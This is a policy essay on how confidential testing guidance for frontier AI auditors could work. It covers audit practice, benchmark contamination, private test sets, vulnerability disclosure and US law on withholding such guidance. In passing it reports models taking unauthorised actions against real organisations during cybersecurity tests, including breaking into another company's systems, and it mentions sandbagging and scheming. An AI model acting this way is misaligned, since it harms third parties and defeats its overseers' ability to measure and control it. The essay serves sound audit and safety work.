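# Confidential testing guidance for third-party auditors of frontier AI models

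## What frontier AI auditors do and where testing guidance fits

A frontier AI audit is an independent check of an AI developer's claims, systems and practices against stated requirements. The auditor collects evidence, much of it from inside the company, and signs a report. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. Laws tend to define these by the computing power used in training, often more than 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines them by performance and includes any system no more than a year behind the state of the art.

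Auditors need to know how models and their safeguards fail, but publishing some of that knowledge can cause problems. A published technique for bypassing a safeguard is just as useful to attackers, and a test question that has circulated online may end up in the next model's training data, after which a correct answer proves little. One possible solution is a guide that only approved auditors may read, and that they may depart from if they give reasons. Whether audits can rely on such guides is an open question, and it has been a practical one since September 2026.

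On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models, keep an internal team that checks the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The accord leaves standards and best practices to regular meetings of the signatories, so the companies being audited will have a large say in what counts as a good audit unless someone else writes the guidance.

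The companies have little time to hire their external auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House announced the companies had agreed to do so by December 31, 2026. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Its author has a stake in the matter, but the worry is reasonable because six companies have promised to hire by the same date.

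Two developers had gone further earlier in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and have continuing access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access much like an employee's, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, and California law provides for auditors that the government licenses or designates.

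### Who does the testing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists METR's work among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. It published a report on OpenAI's o1 model after OpenAI reviewed the text for confidentiality and accuracy.

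Transluce is a nonprofit AI research organisation. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Faculty is a British AI company owned by Accenture, which has the embedded role at Anthropic. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to corporate customers.

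Two government bodies do similar testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before and after release, sometimes with their safeguards off. In July 2026 it gave two models internet access for cybersecurity tests and recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues credit earlier pre-release testing by AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

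### From engagement to report

So far, these organisations have mostly done evaluations, which are narrower than audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Even a good biology test does not show whether a thief could copy the model, how staff use it before release, or who in the company can overrule a warning. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover all of that and to add verification, by which they mean confirming that a particular claim, such as a figure for training compute, is true. Their full procedure is a proposal, and the parts already in use come mainly from evaluations.

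An auditor's work starts with a contract. Outside assessors of OpenAI's models sign non-disclosure agreements, and the excerpts OpenAI has published define confidential information broadly enough to include the agreement's own terms. The auditor and the company also agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four areas of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would check the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

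Short deadlines restrict an audit's scope as much as any clause does. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, the nonprofit SecureBio agreed to test the model's biology capabilities in five business days, although AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. SecureBio cut back its plan and ended up with four days, according to its disclosure, which NPR reported. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

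An auditor with access only to the public product sees a finished model with its safeguards on. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model. It let those working on cybersecurity and biology test it both with and without safety mitigations, so they could distinguish what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, to look for signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance during a test. A full audit would require access to governance records, data on how the company allocates computing power, and staff for interviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a stricter non-disclosure agreement.

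Auditors can test a model in several ways, including by rerunning the developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, reports that assessors usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Reruns reveal scoring errors and show when a result depends on a small change of wording or on a setting that controls how random the answers are.

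When rerunning a test is impractical, an auditor can examine the method instead. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, it trained the models toward harmful uses to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise the procedure. OpenAI changed the final version in response to their comments and gave its reasons when it declined a recommendation.

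Auditors can also use their own tests, which gives them the most independence and the most decisions to make. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the auditor put too little effort into elicitation, and readers can't tell which unless the auditor describes that effort.

Auditors still have to interpret test results. The Forum lists mistakes that reviewers find in safety arguments, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence and assuming that attackers will miss a simple trick. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much about a model outside the settings of the test. This is even harder when models can recognise a test. Stosz shares some of these doubts but still counts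 evaluations among the best evidence the industry has. An auditor therefore has to state how much confidence a finding deserves, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

An audit ends with a report. In the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, the report would set out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives would receive the full text, as would a regulator in some cases, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Developers have more power in current practice. OpenAI's contracts, for example, require its written approval before an assessor publishes. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings expire once their assumptions no longer hold, since a conclusion about a model can go out of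 date within days of an update.

### Criteria, guidance, attack methods and test items

Guidance matters most in the testing and judgment stages, and people easily confuse it with related things. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards keep a novice from getting serious help with a biological weapon.

The *criterion* is the requirement against which the auditor judges that claim, for instance that the safeguards withstand the effort a determined novice could realistically make. *Testing guidance* is advice on gathering and weighing the evidence. It might recommend testing the model without safeguards first, bringing in virologists, and checking whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology (the last example is the Forum's). An *attack method* is a technique for getting the model or its safeguards to fail, such as a particular sequence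 of requests that ends with the model answering one it should have refused. A *test item* is a single question, task or scenario, such as one question from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

These distinctions affect what needs to be kept secret. A guide may include attack methods and test items, but it can also be useful without them. Advice on how many days to allow or how to seal off a test environment gives an attacker very little, and auditors clearly need it. For example, during a cybersecurity evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a misconfiguration by the outside testing firm Irregular gave the model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems, according to Nolan, who cites a report in The Information.

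Test items alone are not guidance. If a model answers 80 per cent of a question set correctly, assessors can't base a decision on that score until someone has argued that the questions measure the right ability and that 80 per cent is too high. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The Forum adds that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Shared guidance could help with that, regardless of who is allowed to read it.

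### Public or restricted, advisory or binding

Anyone who issues a guide has to decide who may read it and whether auditors must follow it. These decisions are independent, so a guide can be compulsory or optional whether it is confidential or published. For frontier AI, some of these four combinations have more examples than others.

| Combination | Nearest real document | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
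| Public and advisory | The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments | Close. It describes what member companies do or consider and prescribes no standard. |
| Public and binding | No example found for frontier AI testing. In finance, AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | A borrowing from another industry. It binds auditors of companies listed in the United States. |
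| Restricted and advisory | The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models | Partial. It concerns review by the government, and outside auditors are not its audience. |
| Restricted and binding | OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors | Partial. The published excerpts deal with secrecy and publication, not with how to test. |

The White House framework is the closest thing to a restricted, advisory guide. Under it, a developer may voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. Trump ordered officials to create the framework in June 2026, and leading developers agreed to it at a meeting on August 4. At that time, the administration did not intend to publish the text. The cybersecurity benchmarking process and the threshold for coverage are classified under the June order, but the framework itself is not, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI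 framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, criticized the choice, objecting that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the technology companies know what is in it. Smaller developers and those with open models did not know how the framework would apply to them, and a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Most of these complaints concern the criteria for which models fall under review and what counts as too dangerous. They are weaker against a guide that keeps the criteria public and withholds only testing technique, although outsiders would still have to trust that the technique is good.

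No official confidential testing guide for outside auditors is publicly known. The public frameworks, laws and bills on AI audits do not contain or announce one, and the White House statement of December 3, as carried by CNA, does not mention one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), published the next day, mentions a deadline for hiring auditors but not how they should test. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, since an agency could give auditors a guide privately. The signatories promised minimum standards by January 31, 2027, but those are for the companies' internal controls. Auditors who start work before then will probably rely on their own methods and on what each developer's contract allows them to see.

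## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

Whoever writes a guide for third-party auditors has to decide, part by part, what to withhold. Publication can help attackers, spoil tests, and reveal a developer's trade secrets. The word "sensitive" covers all three dangers, which makes it easy to withhold a whole document when only a few pages need it.

### What each reason covers, and for how long

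The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding techniques that defeat safeguards, along with any dangerous answers those techniques produced. How long a technique remains a risk depends on whether someone can fix the weakness it exploits. Once a developer has repaired a model that runs on its own servers, a description of the old attack is mostly of historical interest. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so an attack on its safeguards stays useful for as long as the model does. Dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, remain dangerous even after the model that produced them has been repaired or retired.

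Even test items that are useless to criminals, such as mathematics problems, need to be kept from developers and from anyone whose copy might end up in a training set. They no longer need to be secret once testers stop using them.

A developer's trade secrets include how it divides its computing power and how an unreleased safeguard works. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. Auditors come across this material during an engagement, so it appears in their working papers and reports. A guide written beforehand should contain hardly any of it. The claim to secrecy lapses when the company announces the product or competitors work out the method. The claim is also easy to abuse, since a company would rather call a weak safeguard proprietary than admit it is weak.

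Some material, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard, needs protecting both as an attack method and as a test item. The auditor has to show the prompt to the developer so that the developer can fix the weakness, but a developer who has seen the exact prompt can block that wording without fixing the weakness. One solution is to share the prompt and withhold several variants for the retest.

### How public tests spoil

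SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time a standard way to compare models. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own change satisfies hidden tests. Because the projects are public, anyone collecting training data could also collect the human fixes.

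In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, the problem set it had assembled. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they flagged. In 59.4 per cent of the problems, the description or the tests had serious faults. Some tests demanded a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that the report left out. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, but it is at least 16 per cent, since roughly 82 of the 500 problems were found to be faulty.

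OpenAI also looked for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out details, while separate judge models graded the responses and checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identifier.

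OpenAI published examples rather than an overall rate, so the audit proves that the models had seen some problems but doesn't show how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter, recalled from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the description didn't mention. If memory explains all 31 solutions, it raised the model's score by about six percentage points, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. The faulty tests also increase the effect of contamination, because a model that remembers the fix has a large advantage when a test demands a detail that the description omits.

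*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues cites an earlier and much smaller example, in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels its page for the *SWE-bench Verified* set "Flawed".

A model that has learned the questions in a safety audit can look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. Memorising the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge makes it look more dangerous, while learning to refuse the exact questions in a safeguard test makes it look safer. A developer under audit has little reason to look for the second kind of error.

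### Private test sets

Keeping test items private is harder with AI models than with students. Truong and colleagues point out that a tester who uses a company's model over the internet has to send the full question to the company being tested, which could log it.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests whether models can solve unfamiliar puzzles, divides its tasks into tiers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version of the test has public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks. It requires the companies to retain no data, and it leaves web search off in case a model leaks a task. It still expects some leakage, so it releases a new version about once a year. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private set, which determines the results of its competition.

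ARC Prize also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Exposure should help models more on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. This inference is less reliable when the two sets differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the public evaluation tasks seemed easier than the private ones, but that the organisation could not say whether contamination, small samples or uneven difficulty was the cause.

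The rule against retaining data can prevent tests from being run. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a data-retention requirement. An auditor could face the same choice with more at stake, since declining may leave the model unaudited.

Keeping a test's items private does not protect its format either. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompts gave the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning still assigned the right ARC colours to the numbers. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material, though they cannot tell whether that was deliberate or how much it helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises a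 similar possibility about ARC-AGI-3, the next version. That version's format was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5, so Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the private ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the developer Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did about as well as two other models, including Anthropic's own Fable 5. That fits the suspicion, but it is only one test, and Opus 5 may just be better at ARC's kind of puzzle.

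Critics of private tests say that secrecy hides weak methods, and the history of FrontierMath supports them. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the set, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of problems and assumed 10 per cent to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

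Most outsiders could not catch those errors in FrontierMath because they could not see the problems. They could see all of SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit still came 18 months after its release, compared with 19 months for the FrontierMath correction. In both cases, only an organised review by people with full access established how serious the errors were. A restricted guide therefore needs regular review by people who did not write it. ARC Prize has a panel of three outside academics who review its methods and data security, but they do not check each result.

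Secrecy about who can see a test is much harder to defend than secrecy about its items. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement, and that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Disclosing this information would not have helped anyone cheat. A confidential audit guide's authors can likewise publish who paid for it, who owns it and which developers have read it without revealing any of its contents.

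Keeping test items private also prevents replication. Truong and colleagues raise this concern about SEAL, a set of private tests run by the data company Scale AI. Outside researchers cannot rerun the tests or study the errors, and they have more reason to want to check because Scale AI also sells training data to developers. Publishing the test code and a few sample items lets readers inspect the procedure, and a second approved team can repeat the test on the same private items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face recognition in a similar way, keeping the images secret but publishing its protocols and detailed reports. Most researchers must still take the results partly on trust until the testers retire the items and publish them.

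In a few fields, testers can avoid secrecy by using unsolved problems, because a model cannot memorise an answer that does not exist yet. Adamczewski and Bloom published 68 mathematical conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, all unsolved as of August 2026, and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent. The protection weakens as people and models solve the problems, so Epoch AI compares the dates of solutions with models' training cutoff dates. This approach would be very poorly suited to biological weapons, where solving a problem might mean designing a new weapon and publishing the solution would itself cause harm.

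### What software security shows about disclosure

Computer security specialists have argued for decades about whether publishing a vulnerability helps attackers or defenders more. The data suggest that it helps both.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that software companies fixed vulnerabilities faster when they were publicly disclosed. They estimated that disclosure raised the probability of a fix at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

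Attackers also read vulnerability announcements. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. That was the largest increase in a small sample, but even much smaller increases would matter to users who had not yet installed a fix. The study also provides evidence against secrecy, because the attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, while some attackers knew about the weakness and most defenders did not.

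Publication therefore does the most good when a fix is ready or when nothing else will make the company produce one. Coordinated disclosure follows this logic by having the finder tell the company privately and publish after a repair or a deadline. AI has no equally settled practice. At a 2024 workshop described by the blog Freedom to Tinker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test software by breaking into it, said that software testers have rules about whom to tell and when. His own process for AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online. A flaw in one model can also affect every company that builds products on it, so it is unclear whom to tell first.

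The software results only partly apply to AI. A developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, so the dangerous period between a fix's release and its installation may be short. But training a model to resist one attack may leave similar attacks working, in which case even an old attack method gives attackers a good starting point.

Secrecy also fails once attackers find the method for themselves. Two studies of software suggest how quickly that happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 privately held exploits (working methods for using a vulnerability) and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such a stock in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities in widely used software, such as web browsers, are rediscovered each year. If those rates held steady,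 others would know half the stock after about 12 years at the lower rate, or three to four years at the higher rates.

Attackers may well rediscover AI attack methods quickly, because anyone with a chat window can look for them and can use another model to help. Withholding a method is still worthwhile if it delays attackers by even a few months and the developer uses that time to make repairs. A restricted guide should therefore include a review date for each attack method, and auditors should never base their conclusions on the assumption that real attackers do not know the method.

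### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing the whole cipher after a leak is slow and expensive.

In an audit, the test items are the closest equivalent to a cryptographic key. An auditor can change them while keeping the criteria, general method and scoring the same, so by Kerckhoffs's reasoning everything except the items should be safe to publish. Truong and colleagues reach a similar position through a different argument. They distinguish a test's *design*, meaning what it measures and the evidence that it does so, from its *content*, and would publish the design but keep the content private. Their main precedent is the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose publisher releases detailed specifications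 and validity studies but keeps live questions secret.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. Knowing how a good cipher works barely helps an attacker guess the key, but knowing a test's format lets a developer train on thousands of similar items, as the ARC results suggest. New keys are also easy to generate, while a good virology question takes an expert's time to write. An auditor can't replace the whole set every week, so each item has to stay in use longer than a careful cryptographer would want to keep a key.

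Attack methods fit Kerckhoffs's principle even less well, because they describe weaknesses in somebody else's system. Here the principle applies to the developer, whose safeguards should work even when attackers know the methods. If a safeguard works only while a certain trick stays secret, an auditor should report it as a bad safeguard, but that doesn't mean the auditor should publish the trick while the public still depends on it. Smart-card certifiers take a similar approach, publishing how they rate attacks but sharing the detailed methods among themselves.

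Economic theory gives some support for withholding slightly more than the test items. Truong and colleagues review models in which a person knows how an evaluator will measure performance but not how much each measure will count. In some of these models, the uncertainty makes people spread their effort instead of concentrating it on whatever is rewarded most. The results depend on assumptions, such as how much the person dislikes risk, and other models favour openness when people respond to a published standard by actually improving. It seems reasonable for an auditor to publish every kind of misuse it may test, but not which ones it will examine most closely in the current audit.

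One way to apply Kerckhoffs's idea to a guide is to ask what would happen if it leaked. The method is sound if auditors could draw new test items and carry on. If the leak would make the audit worthless because it consisted of a dozen tricks, the audit was probably weak already.

### Sorting a test of biological-misuse safeguards

In the earlier example, a developer claims that its safeguards keep a novice from getting serious help with a biological weapon. The table sorts eight parts of a test of that claim. The public parts would go into a *public companion*, a published document that states the criteria and general method behind a restricted guide.

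| Part of the test | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public | Developers and the public need to know what the safeguards must achieve. |
| Threshold | Public | Nobody can quietly move a published pass mark after seeing the results. |
| Threat model (who attacks, with what skill and resources) | Public in outline, restricted in detail | The detail could show attackers where AI help would matter most. |
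| Effort budget | Public as a minimum | A failed attack means little to readers who do not know how hard the testers tried. |
| Scoring rule | Public, with restricted worked examples | Examples of a "dangerous" answer may themselves be dangerous. |
| Items | Restricted; harmless ones released later | Developers could train a model to refuse these exact questions. |
| Attack methods | Restricted; general descriptions released later | They help attackers until developers have repaired the affected models. |
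| Raw outputs | Restricted, with totals made public | They may contain the very help that the safeguard should have blocked. |

The scoring threshold is the most debatable entry. Truong and colleagues would hide thresholds to prevent gaming, and Brundage and colleagues also want audit criteria protected against gaming. Hiding the threshold makes sense for a leaderboard, but an audit determines whether a company has met a requirement, and a company can't plan to meet one it isn't allowed to read. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to a useful precedent. The US government has long published export control limits, such as the key length of encryption products, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A developer that knows the threshold but not the test questions still has to build safeguards that work on questions it hasn't seen.

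Publishing the effort budget raises a similar worry. If a developer knows from the guide that testers will spend 100 hours on an attack, it may aim for safeguards that last just over 100 hours. Publishing the figure as a minimum and letting auditors exceed it without notice removes most of that incentive. The report can then state how many hours the testers spent.

The scoring rule needs to be public because otherwise two auditors can disagree about whether the same answer counts as serious help. The companion can outline what graders look for and explain how they settle disagreements. Truong and colleagues warn that participants can exploit a fixed, public scoring formula, citing Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model there and published only the strongest. An auditor can guard against this particular trick by fixing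 the model version in advance and reporting every run.

Test items and attack methods that are withheld for later publication should have a release condition that someone can check. Harmless items can be published once testers retire them, but items that contain hazardous information should stay restricted even then. A general description of an attack can be published once the developer has fixed the weakness and the auditor has told other developers whose models may share it. If the developer does nothing, the guide's authors should be able to disclose that the weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it. Otherwise the developer would face none of the public pressure that sped up repairs in software.

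There is no obvious time to release raw outputs. They may be dangerous if the safeguard failed, and they may also contain trade secrets if the auditor could read the model's reasoning. Readers can usually learn what they need from counts and short descriptions, and how to redact the rest is a matter for the audit report.

The restricted column gives an advantage to established auditors, who can learn from current methods that newcomers can't see. De Mooy describes a comparable problem in the government's review of frontier models, where about 100 organisations have access and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. She fears that researchers and smaller firms will never have the standing to negotiate access. Published admission rules and a practice set made from retired items would help. Firms that already had the guide would still be ahead, but a newcomer could use the old items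 to show that it can do the work.

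## What unpublished advice can and cannot require by law

If a government agency writes the restricted part of a guide, public law limits how the agency can use it. In the United States, an agency may give advice in private but needs authorisation from Congress to make law in private. The hard cases are documents that are formally optional but that an auditor would be unwise to ignore.

### Rules and guidance

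The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules. Under its rulemaking provision (5 U.S.C. § 553), an agency that wants to issue a binding rule first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then takes written comments, answers the important ones, and publishes the final text with an explanation, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

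Section 553 exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy", which lawyers usually call guidance. An agency can issue guidance without public comment and change it a week later, but guidance lacks the force of law. To punish somebody, the agency has to prove that the person broke a statute or a rule, not just that they ignored the guidance.

Courts care more about how an agency uses a document than about its label. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency on how industrial plants should monitor their emissions. The document carried a disclaimer that it was only guidance, but the agency treated it as settled. Two years later, in *General Electric v. EPA*, the same court struck down guidance on assessing the risks of PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. That document required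 applicants to use one of two methods and committed the agency to accepting a particular figure. Both documents gave technical advice on measuring a hazard, much as an AI testing guide would.

Suppose a guide advises auditors to spend at least 200 hours attacking a model's safeguards. The figure is advice as long as the agency will accept a 120-hour audit with good reasons for the shorter time. If the agency rejects every audit under 200 hours, a court would probably call the figure a rule that the agency should have proposed in public.

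CAISI could also hire a firm to test a model and require it by contract to follow a confidential manual, because Section 553 does not cover government contracts. It could not impose the manual this way on audits that developers commission, because it is not a party to those contracts.

### Using an unpublished document against someone

Section 552 of the same title, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), requires agencies to publish substantive rules and general statements of policy in the Federal Register, and to post online any staff manuals that affect the public, even if no one requests them. An agency that fails to publish such a document generally cannot rely on it against a person who lacked "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

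The exception for actual notice fits a restricted guide quite well, at least for auditors. An approved auditor who has received the guide has notice of it, so the agency can ask why the auditor skipped a step. The developer has not seen the guide and is not supposed to. To penalise the developer, the agency therefore needs a public requirement and the evidence from the tests. The guide may explain how the auditor found a weakness, but it cannot make the weakness unlawful.

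FOIA's exemptions remove material from all of section 552, so an agency could argue that an exempt guide also escapes the bar on adverse use. Even if a court accepted that argument, constitutional due process would still apply. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice of its changed policy.

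Congress can permit more secrecy than this, as it has in aviation. The Transportation Security Administration can issue binding security directives to airlines without public comment and keep the text confidential. John Gilmore sued over one such unpublished policy after refusing to show identification at an airport. In 2006 a federal appeals court read the policy privately and rejected his challenge, in part because airline staff had told him what his choices were. The agency's power depends on statutes written for transport security, and no federal agency has a comparable power over AI audits.

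### Which exemptions could protect a guide

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Since 2016, an agency may withhold exempt material only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects or if a law forbids disclosure. Even then, it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If ten pages of a 90-page guide describe attack methods, the agency should expect to release most of the other 80. FOIA doesn't cover a guide that a private group writes and keeps to itself, although it may cover a copy that an agency obtains.

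For many years the obvious choice would have been Exemption 2, which covers matters "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". From 1981 the appeals court in Washington let agencies use it to withhold internal manuals that would help people evade the law. Then Glen Milner, a Puget Sound resident, asked the Navy for data and maps showing how far the damage from an explosion at a local weapons store might extend. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters, such as hiring and pay. It therefore does not cover a testing guide, however dangerous the contents. The Court suggested that the government look to other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one.

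Exemption 7(E) is the best remaining ground for withholding testing techniques. It protects techniques, procedures and guidelines for law enforcement investigations. At least for guidelines, the agency must show that release could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law, but it needs little proof of that risk. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), the D.C. Circuit let the IRS withhold its guidelines for settling a type of tax-shelter case without proof that anyone would use them to cheat. A list of current attack methods would easily meet this standard.

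However, the agency must have compiled the record for law enforcement purposes. Civil enforcement counts, and in a 2014 case about emergency plans for dams on the Mexican border, the same court accepted that prevention can count too. But CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to punish a developer, so a guide it wrote today would not easily meet this requirement. A guide for detecting breaches of an audit statute would be more likely to qualify. Even then, a requester could object that a private auditor making a routine assessment isn't conducting a law enforcement investigation.

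Exemption 7(F) has the same threshold and protects records whose release could endanger someone's life or physical safety. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied it to a federal procedure for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency, and held that the government did not have to identify the people at risk. This reasoning would suit attack methods that get a model to give biological-weapons advice.

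The other exemptions are of limited use. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which may well include some tests for biological or cyber weapons, but auditors would then need security clearances. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from someone else. It might protect a method that a testing firm contributed, but not advice that officials wrote. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, so it can cover drafts, but hardly a final guide that an agency has adopted and given to outside auditors.

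FOIA's Exemption 3 is the cleanest way to keep testing guidance confidential, but only Congress can make it available, because it covers records that another statute specifically exempts. Under a 2009 amendment, any later statute must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number. An audit law could do both in one sentence that exempts testing guidance and includes the citation.

### The FRONTIER Act

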